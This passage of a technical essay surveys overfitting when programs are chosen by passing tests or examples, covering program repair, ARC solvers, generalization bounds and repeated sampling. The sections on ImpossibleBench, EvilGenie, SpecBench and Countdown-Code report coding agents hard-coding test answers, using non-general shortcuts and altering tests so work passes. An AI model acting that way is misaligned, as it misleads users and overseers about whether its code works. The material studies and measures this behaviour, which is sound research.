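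The overfitting rate depends on which bugs are counted. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) later summarized these results as an overfitting rate of 92–98% for the three tools. These figures match the share of all attempted bugs for which a tool had no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg), so they seem to include bugs for which the tool had no passing patch either. Among bugs with a passing patch, the share without a correct one is 80% for RSRepair and 89% for GenProg and AE. The same paper cites a separate study of two collections of smaller C programs, which found that 73–81% of patches were overfitting.

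### Testing patches with a second test suite

Qi and colleagues had to judge patches one by one. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues used an automatic method that is closer to how ARC separates training pairs from test inputs. They collected 998 buggy programs that students submitted in a first-year C course. The assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and each had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description. The tool KLEE generated most of the other, choosing inputs to run every branch of a model solution.

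Smith and colleagues used GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) to repair the programs with the instructor's tests, then checked the patches on the other suite. By definition, each patch passed all the tests used to make it, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

The tools produced worse patches when they had fewer tests, as one would expect if untested code is part of the problem. The choice of tests also mattered. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, the tools overfitted much more to KLEE's tests than they had to the instructor's. KLEE's tests ran every branch of the model solution, but the instructor had divided the possible inputs into groups and picked one from each, which seems to have been a better guide to what the program should do.

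If a program already passed most of its tests before repair, then on the held-out tests a patch was more likely to break something that worked than to fix something that didn't. Such a program has few visible faults left to fix and a lot of working code that a patch can damage.

The students overfitted too, so the problem is not limited to machines. They could not see the instructor's tests and were told only how many their program had passed, but their corrected programs still failed some of the held-out tests. The repair tools did no worse than the students.

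### Coding models and tests that contradict the task

The older repair tools had only a program's tests as a guide to its purpose. A language model usually also receives a written description, so researchers can check which one it follows when the two disagree. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the description, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test. A correct program fails the altered tests, so any program that passes violates the description.

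OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when they came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects, but only 2.9% when they came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems. The SWE-bench tasks are more complex and involve many files, and the model had more tools there. These percentages include programs that treat particular test inputs as special cases and cases where the model changed the tests themselves. The mix of these two behaviors varied widely between models.

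The rate also depended heavily on the instructions. In a version of LiveCodeBench with two tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one. That prompt lowered the rate of OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting the models stop and ask a person for help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks because they lost useful feedback.

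These percentages measure how often a model produces a passing program when the honest options are to fail or to report the problem. No correct program can pass an impossible test suite, so every program that passes is wrong. The percentages therefore don't give the false-positive share for ordinary work.

On solvable tasks, special-casing was much rarer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems to three coding agents, systems that let a model edit and run files. The researchers hid 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and let the agents see the rest. The table shows what the agents submitted for the 145 problems whose descriptions and tests agreed.

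| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers to tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Used a shortcut that is not a general solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Passed the visible tests | 114 problems | 70 problems | 92 problems |
| Of these, failed a held-out test | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The false-positive shares, calculated from the last two rows, are about 2%, 9% and 1%. A typical shortcut was to solve small inputs properly and return one fixed answer for large inputs, where that answer was usually right.

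The remaining nine problems were ambiguous. In some, several answers were valid but the tests accepted only one, and in others a test broke the problem's rules. Codex hard-coded answers for four of the nine, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the results are consistent with *ImpossibleBench*, which found that models special-case tests far more often when an honest solution is unlikely to pass.

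Gabor and colleagues also tested newer and older models in the same setup. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hard-coded less than its earlier ones, but there was no clear trend over time across all companies. The researchers caution that stronger models may cheat just as often on harder problems, because a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve.

### Accidental overfitting and deliberate special-casing

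A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may contain an honest mistake, or it may respond to the tests themselves, for instance by recognising a particular test input. The test results look the same in both cases, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code*. Of the six Claude Code programs in the table above that failed only on held-out tests, Gabor and colleagues judged two to be honest attempts, three shortcuts and one hard-coded. Three more shortcuts also passed the held-out tests, because those tests happened to include no input on which they failed. Some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, because the agent had stored only a few of the answers.

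Larger projects create more opportunities for both kinds of failure. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 complete systems, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the held-out tests combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their systems did much worse on the held-out ones. Among the worst tenth of results, the difference between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

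One agent built a database that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. It wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each part worked by itself. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the result, the grouping code could not find the columns that came from the join. Zhao and colleagues do not think the agent did this deliberately. It built what the visible tests checked, and those tests never used two features together.

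Another agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Its program instead looked up the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The lookup table in the list task works the same way, but it took far less work to write.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", a name that suggests cheating. But when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features that failed to work together were much more common. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

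Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. For the database, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points in this experiment, so the agent could handle combinations once it had tests for them. For the compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests the agents could not build the combined features even when visible tests covered them. Like GenProg with its improved test suite, they needed better candidate programs as well as better tests.

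Some programs fall between the two kinds. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "visible-test overfitting" as a behaviour of coding agents, separate from changing the tests. In its example, a patch for the PHP date library Carbon, the agent added a condition because of a particular setting in a visible test. Such a condition might be part of a correct fix, or it might work only for that test. The agent's reasoning shows where the condition came from, but checking whether it is right requires running the patch on other inputs.

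To count special-casing separately from mistakes, Khalifa and colleagues used another language model to check each program for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that would not work in general. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with people's. The researchers counted only programs that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model that never passed them would have had a special-casing rate of zero, which would not be evidence of honesty.

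They used this method to study how training affects the habit. They trained several small models on about 15,600 solutions to a number puzzle, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions passed the puzzle's check by cheating. They then trained the models further by trial and error, rewarding them whenever they passed the check, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems not used in this training. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of passing programs that special-cased the visible tests rose from 4% to 41%. For two others it reached 38% and 17%. When they removed the cheating solutions before training one of the models in a separate run, cheating on the number puzzle stayed near zero.

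## How much a few passed examples can prove

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction e of its possible inputs. It gets a randomly drawn input right with probability 1 − e, and all m independently drawn inputs right with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. A program that is wrong on half its inputs therefore passes three examples with probability 0.5³, or one in eight.

That risk may be acceptable for a single program, but a solver tries many. If it tries N programs that are each wrong on a fraction e of inputs, the average number that pass is

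N(1 − e)ᵐ.

With N = 8,000, e = 0.5 and m = 3, this comes to 1,000 programs. Greenblatt sampled about 8,000 programs per task. The table shows how many of 8,000 wrong programs pass on average for other values of e and m.

| Each program is wrong on | 3 examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of inputs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of inputs | 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 10% of inputs | 5,832 | 2,789 | 0.2 |
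| 1% of inputs | 7,762 | 7,235 | 2,928 |

On a yes/no question, a program unrelated to the rule is right about half the time, so the second row applies. An ARC output is a whole grid, and an unrelated program almost never gets every cell right, so three pairs eliminate nearly all of them. The wrong programs that remain tend to be related to the rule, like the one that rotates a pattern correctly as long as its corner is blue.

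These averages hold even when the programs resemble one another, but similar programs pass or fail together. If a model writes one program 8,000 times in slightly different words, and that program is wrong half the time, all 8,000 have a one in eight chance of passing together. Otherwise none do, so the average number that pass is still 1,000.

The formula counts only wrong programs, so it does not give the false-positive share, which also depends on how many correct programs the model writes.

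### A bound on the error

The same reasoning gives a limit on how wrong a passing program can be. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any of N programs with an error above e passes all m examples is at most N(1 − e)ᵐ. Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), this is at most N × exp(−em). Setting that equal to a small probability d and solving for e gives

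e = (ln N + ln(1/d)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − d, every program that passes has an error no larger than this. Learning theorists call this result a finite-class bound because it covers a finite set, or class, of N programs.

For N = 8,000 and d = 0.05, the numerator is 9.0 + 3.0, or about 12. With 200 examples the bound is 12/200, so a passing program is wrong on at most 6% of inputs. With three examples the bound is about 4.0, which gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

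The approximation with exp accounts for only a little of this, since solving 8,000 × (1 − e)³ = 0.05 directly still allows an error rate of up to 98%. Even if someone wrote one program in advance and tried no others, passing three examples would only show, with 95% confidence, that it was wrong on less than 63% of inputs.

The number of programs, N, affects the bound much less than the number of examples does, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of N. At 200 examples, going from 8,000 programs to a million raises the bound from 6% to about 8%. Lowering it to 1% with 8,000 programs takes about 1,200 examples.

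The passing programs can be good even when the bound is useless, because the bound covers the worst case for any collection of N programs, including one with no correct program. Li and colleagues measured a false-positive share of only 9% on tasks with about three training pairs each. Most of the reason to trust those programs must therefore come from which programs their model tended to write.

### Where the assumptions fail

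The calculation assumes that the examples are random draws from the same source as the test inputs. In ARC, a designer chooses both. The list task shows how much this can matter. If the numbers in each of its three lists had been in random order, the chance of all three lists running from high to low would have been 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or one in 24, and the reversing program would usually have failed. It was certain to pass because the lists given all ran from high to low. In task 1ae2feb7, the designer put yellow and green lines in the test inputs but only red ones in the training pairs. Random draws would have been unlikely to produce that split if all three colours were common.

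A designer can also choose examples that rule out more programs than random ones would. If each yes/no example ruled out half of the remaining programs, 13 would reduce 8,000 programs to one. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a system that chooses inputs in roughly this way and then asks for the correct outputs. Each answer was guaranteed to provide 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information on average, depending on the model, where one bit halves the weight of the remaining possibilities. Inputs picked at random or only for variety guaranteed 0.31 to 0.52 bits. However, an ARC designer picks the pairs without knowing which programs a solver will try, so there is no similar figure for ARC pairs.

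The calculation also assumes that the programs were chosen before the examples were drawn. But a language model writes its programs with the training pairs in its prompt. A lookup table made from those pairs is wrong on almost every other input, so according to the formula it should almost never pass, but it always does. A revised program has the same problem, because the model wrote it after seeing which pairs the previous version got wrong.

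For such programs, N must count every program that the model might have written for any set of pairs, including all possible lookup tables, and not just the candidates. So 1,000 is not an estimate of how many false positives Greenblatt's system produced, and the bound of 4.0, already too large to be useful, is not valid for that system. One remedy is to check the programs on examples that were not in the prompt. Another is to use a bound that covers every program in the language.

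### Occam bounds

A programming language allows infinitely many programs, so a bound cannot be based on their number. It can instead be stricter for some programs than for others, as long as the strictness for each program is fixed before anyone sees the examples. These bounds are named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

One version penalises length. With an alphabet of A symbols there are at most Aᴸ programs of length L, and the logarithm of that number is L × ln A. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give the bound for a program of length L that fits all m examples as

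e = (L × ln A + ln(2L²/d)) / m.

The extra L² is needed because the bound covers programs of every possible length. For the list task, `def f(x): return sorted(x)` has 26 characters. With the 128 characters of the ASCII set and d = 0.05, the numerator is about 136, so the bound is about 45 at three examples and falls below 1 only at 137. The reversing program, `def f(x): return x[::-1]`, has 24 characters, so its bound is slightly lower. Selecting the shorter program would therefore favor reversing over sorting, although few people would consider reversing the more natural rule.

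The bound also depends on how one measures a program's length. Singhal and colleagues calculated it for a short program that checks whether ten particular bits of a 100-bit input contain an odd number of 1s. With 1,000 examples, the bound guarantees an accuracy of 47% if length is counted in characters and 77% if it is counted in Python's words and symbols.

A more general version replaces length with a *prior*, which is a set of probabilities given to programs before seeing the examples, adding up to at most 1. If a program has prior probability P, the bound is

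e = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/d)) / m.

Chan and Cotterell give a short proof and credit the idea to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. The finite-class bound allows each program the same chance of failure, d/N, while the new bound allows d × P. The new chances still add up to at most d, even with infinitely many programs. If the prior gives each of 8,000 programs an equal probability, P is 1/8,000 and the new bound equals the finite-class bound.

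*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the bound can be calculated with any prior, even one that doesn't describe where the true rule came from. A poor prior gives the right program a tiny probability, which makes its bound large but still valid. The prior must not depend on the examples, though, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) states in its version of the theorem.

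With 200 examples and d = 0.05, a program with a prior probability of one in a million has an error bound of 8%, and one with a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ has a bound of 25%. With three examples, no prior gives a useful bound, because even a program with a prior probability of 1 would have a bound of about 100%.

### Richer languages and more wrong programs

A rich language like Python has more wrong programs that fit the examples than a small one like FlashFill's. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) tested how this affects existing tools. They ran five program-writing tools on 180 problems, trying each problem with six grammars, which are the sets of expressions a tool may use. The smallest grammar allowed only tests of whether numbers were equal. The others added, in turn, comparisons such as "greater than", addition and subtraction, multiplication by a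 constant, multiplication of variables, and finally arbitrary whole-number arithmetic.

In each problem, the tool had to find a condition that stays true every time a loop runs and is strong enough to prove that the program's final result is correct. In each round, a tool proposes an expression that fits the examples so far, and a checker either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns an input on which it fails. That input becomes another example.

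All five tools failed on some problems that they had solved with a smaller grammar, and these failures became more common as the grammar grew. Allowing multiplication by a constant made the tool CVC4 fail on 21 problems it could otherwise solve, and allowing multiplication of variables made LoopInvGen fail on 10 such problems.

A larger grammar takes longer to search, and each run had a limit of 30 minutes, so the failures alone don't show that the tools overfitted. Padhi and colleagues therefore compared the number of rounds LoopInvGen took in pairs of successful runs on the same problem. In 65% of pairs, the run with the richer grammar was slower. Of these slower runs, 67% took the same number of rounds, which points to a longer search within each round. Another 27% took more rounds, because LoopInvGen proposed more expressions that fitted the examples and then failed the check. Search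 time seems to have been the more common cause of the slowdowns, but overfitting was a substantial one.

On one problem, LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds and 0.3 seconds when limited to comparisons, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds when allowed arbitrary arithmetic. In the longer run it proposed complicated conditions involving products such as x²y, but its final answer was the same as the one it had found in 57 rounds without multiplying variables.

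Padhi and colleagues also proved "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that if the grammar is rich enough, every tool of this kind needs many examples for some problem. Suppose there are four possible inputs and the answer to each is yes or no, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. A tool that receives at most one counterexample has either none or one of eight (four inputs, each with two possible answers), which makes nine situations. A tool without randomness proposes one rule in each situation, so it can produce at most nine of the 16 rules and misses at least seven. A different tool could propose any one of the missed rules as its first guess.

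In general, with |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs, the number of situations after at most m counterexamples is

Σ |X|! × |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!, for i from 0 to m.

If the grammar can express more rules than this, no such tool can learn all of them from m examples. A grammar with a single rule needs no examples but is useless for any other rule, while a grammar with every possible rule can require an example for every input.

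The proof relies on a problem chosen to defeat each tool, so it does not show that typical tasks are hard. A tool can still do well if it tries the likely rules first. Consistent with this, tools failed less often when Padhi and colleagues ran each one with several grammars in parallel and took the first solution. Larger grammars then tended to reduce failures rather than increase them. A faster version that searches several grammars within one run solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the original LoopInvGen solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

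These tools have a checker that can recognise a correct program, but an ARC solver does not. Padhi and colleagues note that their definition of overfitting does not apply to programming by example, where any program that fits the examples meets the specification. But they cite Inala and Singh's study of a programming-by-example system, in which searching small grammars before larger ones required far fewer examples and found programs that worked better on new data.

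### A language model as the prior

Python is richer than any of these grammars, but a language model assigns some Python programs a higher probability than others. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of its text. This product can serve as P in the Occam bound, as long as the examples used for the check were not in the prompt or the model's training data.

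Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, measured how much a language model can tighten such a bound. They studied short texts that tell an image classifier what each category looks like. These texts correspond to the programs, since people or search algorithms adjust them until they work well on the training images. On ImageNet, the actual error on new images was 25.6%. The bound was 44.8% when it treated all texts of the same length as equally likely, and 31.9% when it used the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior.

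The prior mattered more when there was less data. With 20 images for each of ten categories, the bound with equal probabilities was a useless 168%. Using the language model's probabilities lowered it to 63%, still far above the actual error of 14%. Akinwande and colleagues warn that the bounds may not be formally valid, because the image classifier's own training data may have included some of the same images. The same problem arises when a language model's training data include public ARC tasks.

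A prior can give valid bounds and still predict poorly which program is right. Chan and Cotterell tested this on CodeARC, a set of 1,114 hidden Python functions, with six language models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their system starts from one example and has the model write 64 programs. It groups programs that give the same outputs on 64 check inputs and adds up the weights in each group. It then requests the correct output for one input at a time and stops when one group has more than half the weight.

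For every model, the group with the most weight at the start was right far less often than its weight implied. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs settled on a wrong program, and in another 13% to 49% no program fitted all the answers. The runs that settled on a program had used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, about as many as an ARC task provides. Of them, 52% to 72% chose a wrong program, far above the 9% false-positive share that Li and colleagues found on ARC.

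Some of the difference probably comes from Chan and Cotterell's stricter marking. They used a tool that searches for an input on which the program fails, whereas an ARC program only has to get one or two test inputs right. Li and colleagues had also trained their model specifically for ARC-like tasks. The models in the CodeARC experiment were fairly small, and the largest was the most accurate. Chan and Cotterell add that CodeARC's hidden functions may not be those people would find most plausible, so the models could be better judges of what a person intended.

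The experiment also varied the number of check inputs from 2 to 256 on three of the models. With only a few check inputs, many different programs fell into the same group as the correct one, so a run could end in the right group and still return a wrong program. With more check inputs, runs ended in the right group less often, but when they did, the returned program was more likely to be correct.

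### LLM-PV

Singhal and colleagues use a language model's preferences to find programs, but not to decide whether a program is right. Their method, LLM-PV (PV stands for "propose and verify"), splits 200 labelled examples into two halves. It puts one half in a prompt and asks the model for a short Python function, up to five times. It discards duplicates and programs that fail to run, tests the rest on the other half, called the validation set, and keeps the program with the fewest errors. The method never gives the model the validation results.

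Checking the programs on separate validation examples restores the independence that the finite-class bound needs. If one of five programs gets all 100 validation examples right, the bound with N = 5 and d = 0.05 is (1.6 + 3.0)/100, so with 95% confidence the program is wrong on at most 4.6% of inputs. This holds however the model produced the program, as long as nobody uses the same validation set to guide further attempts.

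Singhal and colleagues also prove a guarantee for cases in which no program is perfect. Let p be the chance that a proposed program has an error of at most ε. If the number of proposals k is at least ln(2/d) / −ln(1 − p), then with probability 1 − d the chosen program has an error of at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/d) / (2v)),

where v is the number of validation examples. For five proposals and 100 validation examples, the second term is 35 percentage points, and p has to be at least 52%. The guarantee is therefore loose at the scale of their experiments. It does show that the model only has to propose a good program often enough for one to appear among the k attempts.

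The method was tested on 13 yes/no tasks, mostly with inputs of 100 bits or digits. In one, the answer depends on whether ten hidden positions out of 100 contain an odd number of 1s. In others, it depends on whether the input is a palindrome, whether its brackets are correctly nested, or whether it is a prime number. A variant of the prime task adds 47 to the number before checking whether it is prime. Another task applies SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, and checks whether the result has an odd number of 1s.

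The comparison methods included standard classifiers, small language models trained on the 200 examples, and large models that answered directly with the examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on new inputs for six of the tasks, where guessing gives about 50%. "Tools" means the model could run code while answering.

| Method | Ten positions | Palindrome | Brackets | Prime | Prime, plus 47 | SHA-256 |
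|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a standard classifier | 49.3% | 83.6% | 49.7% | 61.8% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained further on the examples | 50.5% | 49.6% | 52.7% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 answers directly, with tools | 79% | 91% | 59% | 62% | 56% | 46% |
| LLM-PV with DeepSeek-Coder-33B, no tools | 50.8% | 51.0% | 57.3% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5, no tools | 50.4% | 50.0% | 79.9% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 50.2% |
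| LLM-PV with GPT-5, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.6% | 50.1% |

The direct answers cover only 100 test inputs, so those figures could easily be off by several points. The others use 10,000.

With GPT-5 and tools, LLM-PV reached 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. Without tools, GPT-5 reached 100% on only one, checking whether the whole input has an odd number of 1s. Much of the success therefore came from the model testing ideas on the first half of the examples before it proposed a program. On the ten-position task, GPT-5 treated each example as an equation about which positions count and solved them together. The open models, which had no tools, stayed near 50% on most tasks.

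Tools alone were not enough either. MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, two agent systems that used GPT-5 with tools to train ordinary classifiers, did no better than guessing on most tasks. Singhal and colleagues say this is because a trained classifier is a poor way to represent an exact rule such as a primality test.

The SHA-256 task was a complete failure, although a Python program for it would be very short because the function is in the standard library. If the model had proposed that program, the solver could have confirmed it on the validation set. With "prime, plus 47", accuracy ranged from 78% to 87% across five wordings of the prompt, so rewording did not lead the model to the exact rule. A program that is wrong on about a fifth of inputs will almost certainly fail some of 100 validation examples, so the solver at least has evidence that it has not found the rule.

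Singhal and colleagues also varied the number of examples on three tasks: the ten positions, the primes, and a task that updates each bit from its neighbours before checking for an odd number of 1s. With ten examples, LLM-PV found programs that fitted all the training data on each task, but these programs scored between 49% and 51% on new inputs. With 100 examples it solved the first two tasks, and with 200 it solved all three.

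BLOOM-75M, a small neural network trained for comparison on up to 100,000 examples of each task, fitted almost all of them but scored only about 50% on the ten-position task and the bit-updating task. With 100,000 examples, the length bound guarantees more than 98% accuracy on both tasks for a short program that fits the data, but it doesn't cover a network with 75 million parameters. The bound gives no guarantee at 200 examples, although LLM-PV solved all three tasks with that many.

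## How the number of samples changes the final accuracy

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to sample more programs from the same prompt, without showing the model its earlier attempts. Suppose each sample has a chance p of passing the training pairs and being right on the test input, and a chance f of passing the training pairs but being wrong on the test input. The solver submits the first program that passes the training pairs, and gives up if none of the k samples pass.

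The solver submits a correct program on its third attempt, for example, if the first two programs fail the training pairs and the third passes and is right. The probability of that is (1 − p − f)² × p. Adding up the same kind of term for attempts 1 to k gives

accuracy = p/(p + f) × [1 − (1 − p − f)ᵏ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one program passes. The fraction p/(p + f) is the chance that a passing program is right, which is one minus the false-positive share.

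The table uses p = 0.02 and f = 0.01. The last column assumes that every correct program passes the training pairs.

| Samples | Solver submits a right program | Solver submits a wrong program | Nothing passes | At least one candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 63.5% | 31.7% | 4.8% | 86.7% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

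With ten samples, the solver usually finds no program that passes the training examples and so has nothing to submit. With 100, it nearly always finds one, and its accuracy is close to the ceiling of 66.7%. With 1,000, at least one candidate is certain to be correct, but accuracy rises by only three percentage points because one in three passing programs is wrong, however many samples the solver draws.

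Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that picking at random among the passing programs from all k samples gives the same accuracy as taking the first one that passes. The samples are independent, so their order is random and the first to pass is already a random pick. Iyengar also shows that false positives reduce accuracy by at most k × f compared with a perfect check. With ten samples in the example, that limit is 10 points and the actual loss is 0.8. False positives therefore have little effect on accuracy until the number of samples is large.

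### Easy and hard tasks together

On a single task, each extra sample lowers the chance that no program has passed by the same proportion, so accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. Average accuracy over a whole benchmark usually rises much more slowly. Greenblatt's system, for instance, gained about three percentage points each time the number of samples doubled.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce such a curve. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, on which one sample in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 is right. Ignoring false positives, the average accuracy is 15% with 10 samples, 35% with 100, 55% with 1,000 and 75% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 20 points because the model can then solve roughly one more task. Greenblatt's three points per doubling is about ten points per tenfold increase, which would fit a benchmark with about a tenth of its tasks in each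 tenfold band of difficulty. The curve flattens when no harder tasks are left, or when the model can't solve the remaining ones with any number of samples.

The average success rate of a single sample is a poor guide to the success rate of many samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH collection. Iyengar reports that ten attempts at each problem solve 61% of them, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

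Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out which mixtures of task difficulty produce slow progress. When the number of samples k is large, the share of unsolved tasks is proportional to k⁻ᵇ if the number of tasks with a single-sample success rate near q is proportional to qᵇ⁻¹ for small q. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. With b = 0.3, halving the share of unsolved tasks takes about ten times as many samples. Over a limited range of k, such a curve can look much like a constant gain in accuracy each time the number of samples doubles.

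In tests of the Pythia family of models on 128 MATH problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of samples, while the average failure rate fell more slowly, following a power law. In a separate experiment, on prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, one model's average success rate rose faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked on that model within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average.

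### Large Language Monkeys

Much of the optimism about repeated sampling comes from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured oracle accuracy, which they call *coverage*.

They estimated coverage for smaller budgets from the same samples. If C of N samples are correct, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one correct sample is

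1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

If two of ten samples are correct and we draw k = 3 of the ten at random, the chance of drawing at least one correct sample is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Averaging this chance over problems gives the usual *pass@k* score for coding models.

Coverage kept rising with more samples in almost every experiment. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models were the exception, solving no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o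 solved 24% for $39.

Coverage equals accuracy only if the solver can recognise a correct sample. On the coding problems, Brown and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests. A solver that chose programs using the same tests would get the 56%, but that figure would include any wrong programs that passed. Brown and colleagues also found other faults in benchmark tests. The tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the collection lists as correct.

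On MATH, the solver had no tests to run. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, by another model's scores, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vote picks the most common answer, so a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples doesn't change the result.

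High coverage on short-answer questions may include lucky guesses. Honovich and Levy (2025) found in *Keep Guessing?* that listing likely answers to MATH problems matched or beat repeated sampling with far fewer attempts. Brown and colleagues had checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found it sound in over 90% of cases, but those answers came from GSM8K, an easier set of problems. Guessing is less of a concern on ARC because each answer is a whole grid.

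### HumanEval, MBPP and their extended tests

Counting false positives requires a second, stricter set of tests, which is available for two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval contains 164 problems, each with a written description and an average of 9.6 tests. MBPP contains similar simple tasks.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus to add tests to such collections. It works as follows:

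1. ChatGPT sees the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes new inputs that cover difficult cases.
2. EvalPlus makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. It discards inputs that the problem does not allow.
4. It runs the reference solution on the remaining inputs to get the correct outputs.

The extended collection, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average. MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as MBPP, according to the EvalPlus project page.

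In one HumanEval problem, the program must return the numbers that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program found the right numbers and sorted them, but then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve their order. The original tests had shared numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which came out in the right order by accident. When both lists are [6,8,1], the program returns [8,1,6].

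Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. With the added tests, the largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval beat it on HumanEval+. A smaller version of the extended suite, with 16 tests per problem, caught nearly as many wrong programs as the full one. Liu and colleagues had chosen those tests partly because they exposed wrong programs by other models, so the quality of the tests mattered more than their number.

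### The ceiling from imperfect tests

In *Large Language Monkeys*, several weak models overtook stronger ones when they had more attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether this would hold if programs were chosen with one set of tests and graded with another. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to choose programs and the extended tests to grade them. For most models, they had at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

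Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong, and the relationship was close to a straight line across several families of models. Drawing more samples therefore cannot always make up for a weaker model. If 85% of a weak model's passing programs are right and a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model cannot catch up, because even unlimited samples only guarantee a program that passes. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

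Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. More than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong on roughly half of the HumanEval problems in the analysis and two fifths of the MBPP problems. On the other problems, the original tests were nearly good enough, and a weak model could gain more from extra samples.

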